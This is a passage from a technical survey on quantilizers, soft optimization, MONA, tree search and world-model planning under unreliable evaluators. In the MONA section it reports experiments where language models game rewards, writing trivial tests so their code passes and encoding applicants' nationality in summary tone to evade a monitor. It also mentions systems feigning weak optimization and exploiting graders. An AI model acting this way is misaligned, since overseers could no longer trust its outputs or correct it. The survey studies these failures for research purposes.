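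How seldom follows from the definition. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the top fraction have P(a) = 0. The others keep their relative probabilities, and dividing them by q makes them sum to 1. P(a) therefore never exceeds p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. Adding up over all actions gives

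Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

Suppose that people cause a disaster in one of every million decisions, and q = 0.01. The quantilizer then causes a disaster in at most one of every 10,000 decisions. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1 percent. If disasters were unrelated to the score, the rate would stay at one in a million. A maximizer has no such limit, because it takes the highest-scoring action every time, even if that action is disastrous.

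Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a rule gave some action a probability above p(a)/q, a harm that only this action causes would break the limit. The best rule therefore gives the full p(a)/q to the highest-scoring actions until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

### Best-of-N has a similar bound

Best-of-N can return an action only if at least one of its N draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most N × p(a). Its expected harm is therefore at most N times that of the base distribution. With N = 100, a one-in-a-million disaster again has a probability of at most one in 10,000. For the same bound on risk, the quantilizer achieves a slightly higher average score. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, it averages 2.67 at q = 0.01, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100.

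Unlike best-of-N, a quantilizer allows the search effort and the bound to be set separately. For example, a system could draw 1,000 candidates and pick at random among the ten with the highest scores. A one-in-a-million disaster has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being drawn, and the system then picks it at most one time in ten, so the limit is still one in 10,000. In general, the system can multiply a disaster's original probability by at most the number of draws divided by the number of finalists. Drawing more candidates at the same ratio leaves the bound unchanged but barely raises the average score, which is already about 2.65 with 1,000 draws and can never pass 2.67.

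A lower q does not always give better results. In the earlier example where one candidate in 1,000 has a false score of 10 and a true quality of −2, a quantilizer would do as follows:

| q | Share of outputs with the false score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.52 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −2.00 |

At q = 0.001, the flawed candidates fill the entire top fraction. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, but it allows a thousandfold increase in the probability of failure, which is enough to make a one-in-1,000 failure certain.

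Limiting the KL divergence gives weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A KL limit bounds the average logarithm of P(a)/p(a), whereas a quantilizer bounds the ratio for every action. Chi-squared regularization, a later method, bounds the ratio's average. A system can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 10 percent with a KL divergence of only 1.06 nats. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has a q of about 0.35, which keeps the disaster's probability below three in a million.

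### Where the guarantee fails

The bound is relative, so it gives little protection when the base distribution is unsafe. If people cause the disaster once in 1,000 decisions, the bound at q = 0.01 allows it once in ten. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. Imitating people does no net harm on average. If the score happens to favour the harmful half, a quantilizer can do 1,000 units of harm every time. Under the bound, this only doubles the expected harm of the base distribution, because lost benefits don't count.

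The limit also applies to good actions. If people come up with a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

Over repeated decisions, quantilizing each one separately still multiplies total harm by at most 1/q if the harms add up. But the factors multiply for some harms that depend on a combination of actions. After three decisions at q = 0.01, the bound is 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, so a one-in-a-million combination could become certain. To keep the bound at 100 over 100 decisions, the system would have to choose from the top 95.5 percent each time, which is close to imitation.

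Taylor's example of choices that are harmless individually but dangerous together is a program that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution gives each option a probability of one half, so no single choice can be more than twice as likely as under that distribution. But if another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, then runs the result as software after a million minutes, the trades could encode a dangerous program. Taylor did not expect a quantilizer to do this, but the case shows that a designer can't safely assume the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action.

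The system could instead rank whole sequences of actions and quantilize those. Taylor compared the two approaches in a two-turn game where the player names a number between 0 and 1 each turn and scores the sum, with every number equally likely under the base distribution. At q = 0.125, choosing each number separately gives an average total of 1.88 but can multiply the risk of a harmful pair by 64. Choosing both numbers as a pair lowers the average to 1.67 and multiplies the risk by at most 8.

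The page *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety and rationality, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. This seems right for agents that plan over long periods. But for a language model giving single answers, sampling from the base distribution is easy, and the open question is how to choose q.

### Choosing q from the evaluator's error

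In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, an Alignment Forum post, Gillen (2023) objects to setting q by deciding how much harm is acceptable, because the designer knows neither the harm function nor the acceptable amount. Gillen proposes deriving the amount of optimization from the measured reliability of the evaluator. Taylor had already published a simpler version of the argument.

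Suppose that tests on ordinary actions show an average gap of at most ε between score and true value. This gap is never negative, so the quantilizer's bound applies to it as it does to harm. Among the selected actions, the average gap is at most ε/q, and therefore

expected true value ≥ expected score − ε/q

Lowering q raises both the expected score and the possible error. The designer picks the q with the highest guaranteed value. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the guarantees are:

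| q | Expected score | Guaranteed value, ε = 0.05 | Guaranteed value, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −2.33 | 2.17 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | −46.63 | −1.63 |

The best setting is about q = 0.1 when the evaluator's average error is 0.05, and about q = 0.014 when the evaluator is ten times as accurate.

Gillen's version replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, which a system could learn from people's ratings of completed tasks. The designer uses examples kept out of training to estimate how well this distribution predicts true values for ordinary behaviour, and adds a safety margin. The system considers every utility function compatible with that estimate and picks the behaviour whose worst case is best. The result is often a quantilizer. Sometimes it also leaves out the highest-scoring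 options because their estimates are too uncertain.

The safety margin can limit optimization more than necessary. Gillen cites a program that reads handwritten digits, for which the theoretical bound on error was about 16 percent and the estimated actual error was 1.8 percent. In the table above, a designer who overstated ε by a factor of ten would choose from the top 10 percent when the top 1.4 percent was justified. Gillen acknowledges that the method will severely limit what systems can do until evaluators improve. The method also gives no useful information about situations that never occur under the base distribution, and a deceptive system might only pretend to optimize weakly.

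One commenter on Gillen's post expected designers to keep allowing a little more optimization, with each increase seeming harmless, until one caused harm. Gillen hoped that designers would be less tempted to change a q derived from theory than one set by hand. Another commenter pointed out that nearly every way of restraining an optimizer, including a KL penalty, is the best solution to some worst-case problem. On this view, having a guarantee is no reason to prefer one method over another, and designers have to ask which kind of evaluator error they face.

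To address the problem of combined actions, Gillen suggested choosing the actions in a plan one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the earlier choices, so that the whole plan stays within its limit. A commenter doubted that anyone could often calculate those probabilities exactly. Gillen agreed that it might be hard and hoped that approximations would be good enough.

### Turner's objection to graders

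Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, had argued in 2022 that such limits address the wrong part of the problem. Turner criticized a design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's only aim is a high grade. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor looks for plans with high estimates, whether or not they produce diamonds. A plan that gets a falsely high estimate meets that aim as well as one that works, so the actor looks for weaknesses that the grader has to guard against.

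Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would judge to be hard work. At first, either version of the son studies. As the second becomes more intelligent, he learns what sways her judgement and looks for plans that exploit it. The first has no reason to look for such plans, because fooling his mother would not count as working hard.

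Turner thought that improving the grader would not help much, and was about 90 percent confident that developers would not train a secure grader, even one somewhat more intelligent than the actor. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising it, except when the planner knows how the judge decides. Turner also noted that the problem seems equally severe for simple goals, such as moving one strawberry, and took this as a sign that the design is at fault, rather than the difficulty of describing human values.

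A quantilizer weakens the search but keeps these roles. Turner and a co-author, Garrett Baker, asked where its base distribution and threshold would come from, and whether any threshold would give mostly good plans if all plans were equally likely beforehand. They preferred an agent with different motives, whose own values guide which plans it thinks of. Such an agent might consider two or three plans for the day and avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. The objection concerns what a trained agent wants, so it doesn't rule out using grades during training.

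Gillen replied that the base distribution should imitate people, or at least consist of behaviour whose results people can evaluate, and that the threshold should be based on the uncertainty about the utility function. Good thresholds exist if that uncertainty is known accurately enough. Gillen conceded that starting from all plans with equal probability would require far more optimization and a far more accurate evaluator.

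Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the comparison. Turner had assumed that the mother succeeds in giving her son the right values, but he might instead come to value challenges and enrol in ever harder courses while his grades fall. If trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward them, the agent may likewise come to value pictures, and it would pursue that wrong goal as hard as the other agent pursues high grades. Shah also thought that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors, and that it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan. Considering only three plans is no protection in itself, because something had to select those three.

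Turner answered that slightly wrong values are less dangerous than a slightly wrong grader, since an agent doesn't search for errors in its own values. Shah replied that an agent with wrong values still works against the people who wanted different ones. The argument depends mostly on whether a set of values or a grader is easier to get right, and neither had experiments to settle that.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked how anyone would instil the right values, and noted that people still join cults even though they don't search through all plans. Dai also worried that systems that maximize would outcompete those that don't. Yet another commenter thought this worry was misplaced, because maximizing uncertain estimates mostly selects noise and useful systems would choose more randomly. Dai pointed out that choosing randomly, weighted by score, makes little difference when one option scores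 far above the rest, as with the false score of 10 in the earlier temperature example.

### Shortening the horizon

Shah was later the senior author of a proposal that keeps the overseer and restricts what the agent learns to plan for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the way reinforcement learning normally works. It trains each action on the rewards of all later steps as well as its own, so an agent can learn to prepare in an early step for a trick that pays off in a later one. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

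immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

This limit doesn't depend on the amount of training. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer to win approval for the current step, so Turner's objection applies within each step.

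The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments, with the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Across ten runs of each method, MONA's programs earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The setup was artificial in that the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave room for improvement.

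The second environment involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it reported a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with identical finances, it wrote that the expenses left "very little disposable income".

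When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's accuracy dropped sharply, while MONA's results stayed the same. MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The evidence that the monitor caused the hiding is weaker. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

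The third environment was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each block it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw a block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed in both. MONA agents, which optimize one step at a time, pushed in one block as intended. The experiments also varied the horizon and the accuracy of the approval. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but if the horizon was too long, it blocked the camera. Even with very inaccurate approval, some horizons in between gave good results.

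MONA relies on the overseer to predict consequences instead of observing them. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that checks for the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The researchers therefore advise keeping each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately.

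A MONA agent performs worse when it misses good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought the move was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned to play it. This caution would be pointless in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. The researchers expect MONA to be most useful where evaluations of outcomes are unreliable and systems are far more capable than today's. For current systems, they recommend more monitoring first.

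## Tree search guided by learned evaluations, 2016 to 2023

AlphaGo, the program that played move 37, had separate parameters for search effort and for trust in its evaluator. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. The methods that worked in chess had not worked well in Go. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, and researchers had doubted that any evaluator could judge positions well enough to make a shorter search worthwhile.

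AlphaGo's *policy network* learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It gives each legal move a probability, called the move's *prior*, and these priors form the base distribution. The *value network* is the evaluator and predicts who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete games, it memorized the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone. They solved this by training it on one position from each of 30 million games that the program played against itself.

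### The PUCT rule

Like the UCT programs of the previous decade, AlphaGo builds its search tree through repeated *simulations*. Each has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The program starts at the current position and follows the most promising moves until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new position there, at once or after several visits, and the policy network supplies priors for the moves.
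3. **Evaluation.** It estimates who is winning in the position it has reached.
4. **Backup.** It adds this estimate to the running average of every move on the path.

The number of simulations per move sets the search effort. In the selection step, the program follows the move with the highest value of

average evaluation + c × prior × √n / (1 + m)

where n is again the number of visits to the current position and m the number of visits to the move. This rule, a variant of UCT, goes by the name *PUCT*. Its first term follows the evaluator. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. The constant c is a trust setting, because it determines how much the prior counts against the evaluator's scores.

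A low prior can exclude a move from the search. Suppose that evaluations run from 0 to 1, an unvisited move counts as 0, c is 1.25, and one move has nearly all of the prior and keeps an average of 0.5. After 800 simulations, the search has not tried any move with a prior below about 1.5 percent. After 80,000, that limit has dropped to about 0.14 percent. The two settings are therefore not fully independent. A designer who raises only the number of simulations also increases the evaluator's influence over unusual moves.

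When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average evaluation would have been riskier, because a few overestimates can give a rarely visited move the highest average. If the most visited move did not also have the highest average, the match version searched for longer.

### AlphaGo's mixing weight

The value network was not AlphaGo's only evaluator. The program also played a quick game to the end from the position it had reached, using a much simpler policy that needs two microseconds per move. Such a game is a *rollout*. AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate v with the rollout's result z:

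(1 − λ)v + λz

λ is an explicit trust setting. At λ = 0 the program relies on the value network alone, and at λ = 1 on rollouts alone. Silver and colleagues compared three values of λ in a tournament with five seconds per move, and repeated the comparison with a simpler source of priors in place of the policy network. The ratings are in Elo points, where a 230-point lead corresponds to winning 79 percent of games.

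| λ | Evaluator | Rating with policy network | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Value network only | 2177 | 1655 |
| 0.5 | Equal mixture | 2890 | 2077 |
| 1 | Rollouts only | 2416 | 1457 |

With the policy network, the mixture of value network and rollouts won at least 95 percent of its games against either evaluator alone. The two evaluators make different mistakes because the value network approximates the outcome of strong play, while a rollout gives the exact outcome of weak play. Averaging two independent, equally large errors reduces their standard deviation by 29 percent, but averaging doesn't help if the errors are always identical.

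Moving λ from 0 to 0.5 gained 713 points, slightly more than the 687 gained by running 40 search threads instead of one at two seconds per move. Only three values of λ were tested, which is too few to locate the best one. The right weight also appears to depend on the prior, since in the table rollouts were the better single evaluator with the policy network and the worse one without it.

### MuZero searches in a learned model

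AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned without human games and dropped the rollouts, which amounts to setting λ to 0. It still needed the rules of the game to determine the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches using a learned model in place of the rules.

MuZero has three connected networks. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third gives the priors and the value for a hidden state. The networks are trained only to predict rewards, priors and values accurately over five imagined moves, so a hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the board. The tree search uses PUCT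 as before, but the second network predicts every position after the current one. A move can now get a high score because the third network misjudged a position or because the second predicted a position that the move would never have produced.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then varied the search effort of the trained programs. In Go, strength kept rising up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times the search time used in training, and MuZero matched a search that used the real rules. In Atari, the average score across 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell a little. The researchers tentatively attributed this to the learned model being less accurate in Atari. The policy network also played well there with a single simulation, so search had less room to improve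 its play.

### How much planning MuZero needs

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of search in MuZero. Search provides better moves for the policy network to imitate, chooses the moves that generate training data, and chooses the moves in the final test. They tested these uses on eight tasks, including two Atari games, Go on a 9×9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three physical control problems. They scored performance on a scale from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for the full program.

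| Where the program used full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead in training) | 46.7 |
| Choosing moves to imitate | 68.5 |
| Generating training data | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Even then, deep search was rarely necessary, and looking two moves ahead gave reasonable results in Go and Sokoban.

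The researchers then varied the number of simulations in the final test on seven of the tasks, excluding Go. The usual budget of 10 to 50 simulations scored 7.4 points higher than no search. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the usual budget, although Acrobot (a control task) and Sokoban improved slightly. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator, which removes any model errors that may accumulate over long imagined sequences, raised scores by only about 2 points at the larger budgets. A better model would therefore not have made extra search very valuable on most of these tasks.

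In a further test, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn and ignores the prior. Performance fell sharply, even with the true simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so after five steps of search the program has evaluated each action once and picks the one with the highest value. This performed much worse than following the policy network without any search, probably because the value network had rarely been trained on the results of improbable moves and made large errors on them. Choosing the highest value then favours the most overestimated move, an example of the optimizer's curse.

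### The prior keeps the search on familiar ground

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found the same pattern in the learned model itself. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. In sampled situations, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The errors were larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agent learned later.

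Next they ran MuZero's search with and without its prior. To isolate the learned model, they replaced the value network's estimates with rollouts inside the model. Without the prior, search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout, and in the pole task it did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. More simulations quickly made up for a missing prior when the search used the true dynamics, but not when it used the learned model. Measurements in the pole task supported the explanation that the prior steered the search towards sequences that the model predicted more accurately.

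In AlphaGo, the prior saves time by skipping moves that are probably bad. In MuZero, it also limits how far the search can exploit errors in the model, which AlphaGo's designers did not need it to do. This effect is much like that of the uncertainty penalties that other researchers deliberately added to learned models. He and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Jean-Bastien Grill and others that PUCT's visit counts approximately maximize value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The formula with β solves the same kind of problem for language models.

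This protection also means that a plan the current policy would almost never try gets few visits, however good it is. Even with the prior, planning improved only modestly on the policy network in two of the tasks, and in Breakout it did not beat the policy network.

### An adversary for KataGo

None of these experiments involved an opponent looking for the evaluator's errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a policy network and a value network with PUCT search, and counts its search effort in *visits*, which correspond to simulations. The researchers estimated that it was already superhuman at 128 visits per move.

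The adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. In its own tree search, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary learns little from losing every game, training started against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to newer ones, then to versions with more search.

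The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the rules for computer play KataGo was then behind. After KataGo's last move in these games, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent, but it won only 1.2 percent of them. The adversary lost every game after the researchers added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while the outcome can still change.

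They then trained a second adversary against the defended version, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player would see the danger in time. KataGo's predicted chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

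| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Defended | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 | Defended | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 4,096 | Undefended | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | Undefended | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | Undefended | 72% of 50 games |

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to exploit this weakness from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

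### Using search to make up for a wrong evaluator

Increasing the search from 4,096 to ten million visits per move, about 2,400 times as many, lowered the adversary's win rate from 97.3 to 72 percent. The second figure comes from only 50 games and is uncertain by about 12 points either way. A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end home computers.

More search did help. Simple attacks, such as playing along the edge of the board, stopped working once KataGo had four visits. Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the ring-building adversary. They reran KataGo with more visits on the last position in each game that it could still have won. It chose a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

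Search corrects evaluation errors most easily when the errors vary between evaluations, because averaging then cancels some of them. KataGo's value network misjudges the ring in position after position, so even an average over a million evaluations is wrong. In minimax pathology, by contrast, independent errors accumulate with depth. KataGo's scores change only when the search reaches positions where the capture is imminent, and it has no second evaluator that could detect the error earlier.

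An opponent can also push that point further away. The final adversary had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier adversary's wins against KataGo with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five other positions, taken from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

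### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers tried to correct the evaluator instead. From December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent when it used 100,000.

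Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after more training, along with two others. For each, they trained new adversaries and measured the results at 65,536 visits per move:

- **More training on ring positions.** KataGo's May 2024 network had trained on many more examples, including some from newer attacks. An adversary that built larger rings won 56 percent of games.
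- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The last adversary won 42 percent of games.
- **A different network design.** KataGo's network processes the board through local patterns, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that doesn't have this restriction. An adversary won 78 percent of games against it.

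Training KataGo on particular attacks largely protected it against those attacks, but not against new variants that a human player would find no harder to stop. Nine rounds of this training did make search more useful. One new adversary won 81 percent of games against the resulting program at 512 visits, but a version of that adversary trained for longer won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. Before the training, the original adversary had won nearly all its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

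Similar errors occur without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) tested programs on book problems about whether a group of stones can survive. In one problem, the player must let the opponent capture several stones and then capture in return. An AlphaZero-style network badly misjudged some positions, perhaps because this sequence is rare in its training games. Storing patterns and reusing them when they recurred corrected the search's averages sooner and made the solver about 11 times as fast on that problem.

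## Planning inside learned world models, 2018 to 2026

Robotics researchers faced the same problem as MuZero's designers, often without a policy network to keep the search to situations like those in the training data. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an agent's actions. The idea is old, but *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with reviving it.

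Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. When the model's predictions were nearly deterministic, the agent survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the model and 193 in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then raised a temperature setting that made the predictions more random, which made such tricks unreliable. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent survived an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. At 1.3, its average survival in the game fell to 753 steps.

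A planner can exploit a model in the same way without training. Most planners in this section use the *cross-entropy method*. It draws random action sequences, uses the model to predict where each one leads, scores the outcomes, keeps the best few sequences and draws the next set around them. After several rounds, the agent carries out the first part of the plan, observes the result and plans again. The evaluator is the world model together with the rule that scores predicted outcomes.

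The number of plans and the number of rounds set the search effort. The *horizon* is the number of steps in each plan. A longer horizon requires more computing and also makes the choice depend more on predictions built on earlier predictions. If a model has a 2 percent chance of going badly wrong at each step, 10 percent of five-step plans go wrong somewhere, and 64 percent of 50-step plans do.

### Four protections, 2018 to 2020

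In 2018 Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". It trains several networks on the same data, and their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. PETS runs each plan through different networks and averages the predicted rewards, so if only one of five networks predicts a benefit, the plan is credited with about a fifth of it. PETS doesn't penalize the disagreement itself, so it can still choose such a plan if the predicted benefit is large enough.

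MBPO, which Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019 in *When to Trust Your Model*, trains a policy on imagined sequences that start from situations the agent has been in and last only a few steps, often just one. Many short sequences can provide as much training data as a few long ones, so the amount of imagined experience can be set separately from the reliance on distant predictions. In Janner and colleagues' worst-case analysis, the best choice was not to use the model at all. They justified short sequences by measuring how well their models predicted the behaviour of new policies.

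Two methods from 2020 address *offline* learning, in which the agent has only a fixed set of recorded data and can't find out by trial that its model is wrong. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, replaces the predicted reward r for taking action a in state s with

r − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's uncertainty and λ is the trust setting. If λu is always at least as large as the loss that a model error at that point could cause, the penalized total is a lower bound on the plan's true return. In practice, MOPO uses the largest uncertainty that any network in an ensemble predicts for itself, and nothing guarantees that this is large enough.

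MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, moves the imagined sequence to a *halting state* when the networks' predictions for an action differ by more than a threshold. The agent can't leave this state and receives a reward of −κ there. The threshold and κ are therefore MOReL's two trust settings.

### How λ reverses a choice

Suppose that a planner has considered 100 four-step plans, and that two of them lead the field:

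| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, predicted reward | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Plan A, uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Plan B, predicted reward | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Plan B, uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |

With MOPO's penalty, plan A scores 8 − λ and plan B scores 12 − 5λ, so the planner chooses B when λ is below 1 and A when it is above 1. For example, A scores 7.5 and B scores 9.5 at λ = 0.5, while A scores 6 and B scores 2 at λ = 2. Changing λ doesn't change the search effort, because the planner still compares the same 100 plans over the same four steps.

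If u measures disagreement and the threshold is 1, MOReL's rule sends plan B to the halting state after its third step. Plan B then scores 2 + 3 + 3 − κ, which is less than 8 for any positive κ. With a two-step horizon, the planner instead compares 4 with 5 and starts on plan B. This avoids relying on the doubtful predictions but leaves out what happens after the second step of either plan.

This helps only if the uncertain predictions are also too favourable. If plan B would actually earn 12, the planner with λ = 2 gives up 4 points.

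### The old benchmarks and their successors

These methods became known for their results on simulated bodies learning to move. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, PETS needed an eighth of the experience that soft actor-critic did and 1/125 of what PPO did, both leading methods without a model. With a four-legged body, MBPO took 300,000 steps to match soft actor-critic's performance at 3 million. MOPO did well when the task differed from the recorded behaviour, for example when the half-cheetah had to jump and the data mostly showed it running. MOReL reported the best results on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset.

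Newer methods such as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 have replaced those earlier ones as the usual comparisons on physical control tasks, and many planners use models that predict features of camera images. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* that researchers usually compare one prominent family of these models on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and on two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. Yin and colleagues' best success rates on these three tasks are 94.7, 98.7 and 100 percent, which leaves little room to tell better models apart.

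### Uncertainty as a warning of danger

MOPO and MOReL rely on the assumption that a model's uncertainty shows where plans are likely to go wrong. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measures distances with 32 lidar beams but doesn't observe how the obstacles move. The planner always compared 50 ten-step plans, while Wang varied the warning signal used in the penalty and the penalty's weight λ. One signal was uncertainty, measured as disagreement within an ensemble. The others were a small network trained on past collisions, the predicted time to a collision, and the distance to the nearest obstacle.

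| λ | Collisions with uncertainty penalty | With collision network | With time to collision | With obstacle distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Each figure comes from 200 episodes. If the episodes are treated as independent samples, the rise from 26 to 34 percent has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, so there is only weak evidence that the uncertainty penalty does harm, but stronger evidence that it failed to make the robot much safer. Uncertainty correlated only weakly with closeness to an obstacle (0.108), and near moving obstacles the correlation was slightly negative. Once the robot has seen an obstacle, the model can predict quite well what will happen near it, including a crash.

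But without an uncertainty penalty, this planner's objective contained only the distance to the goal and a small cost for large actions, with no term for avoiding obstacles. The experiment shows that uncertainty is a poor substitute for a missing part of the objective. In MOPO's intended use, the reward already counts collisions, and the penalty guards against the model being wrong about them. Wang also limits the claim to settings with hidden information and abrupt costs, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better elsewhere.

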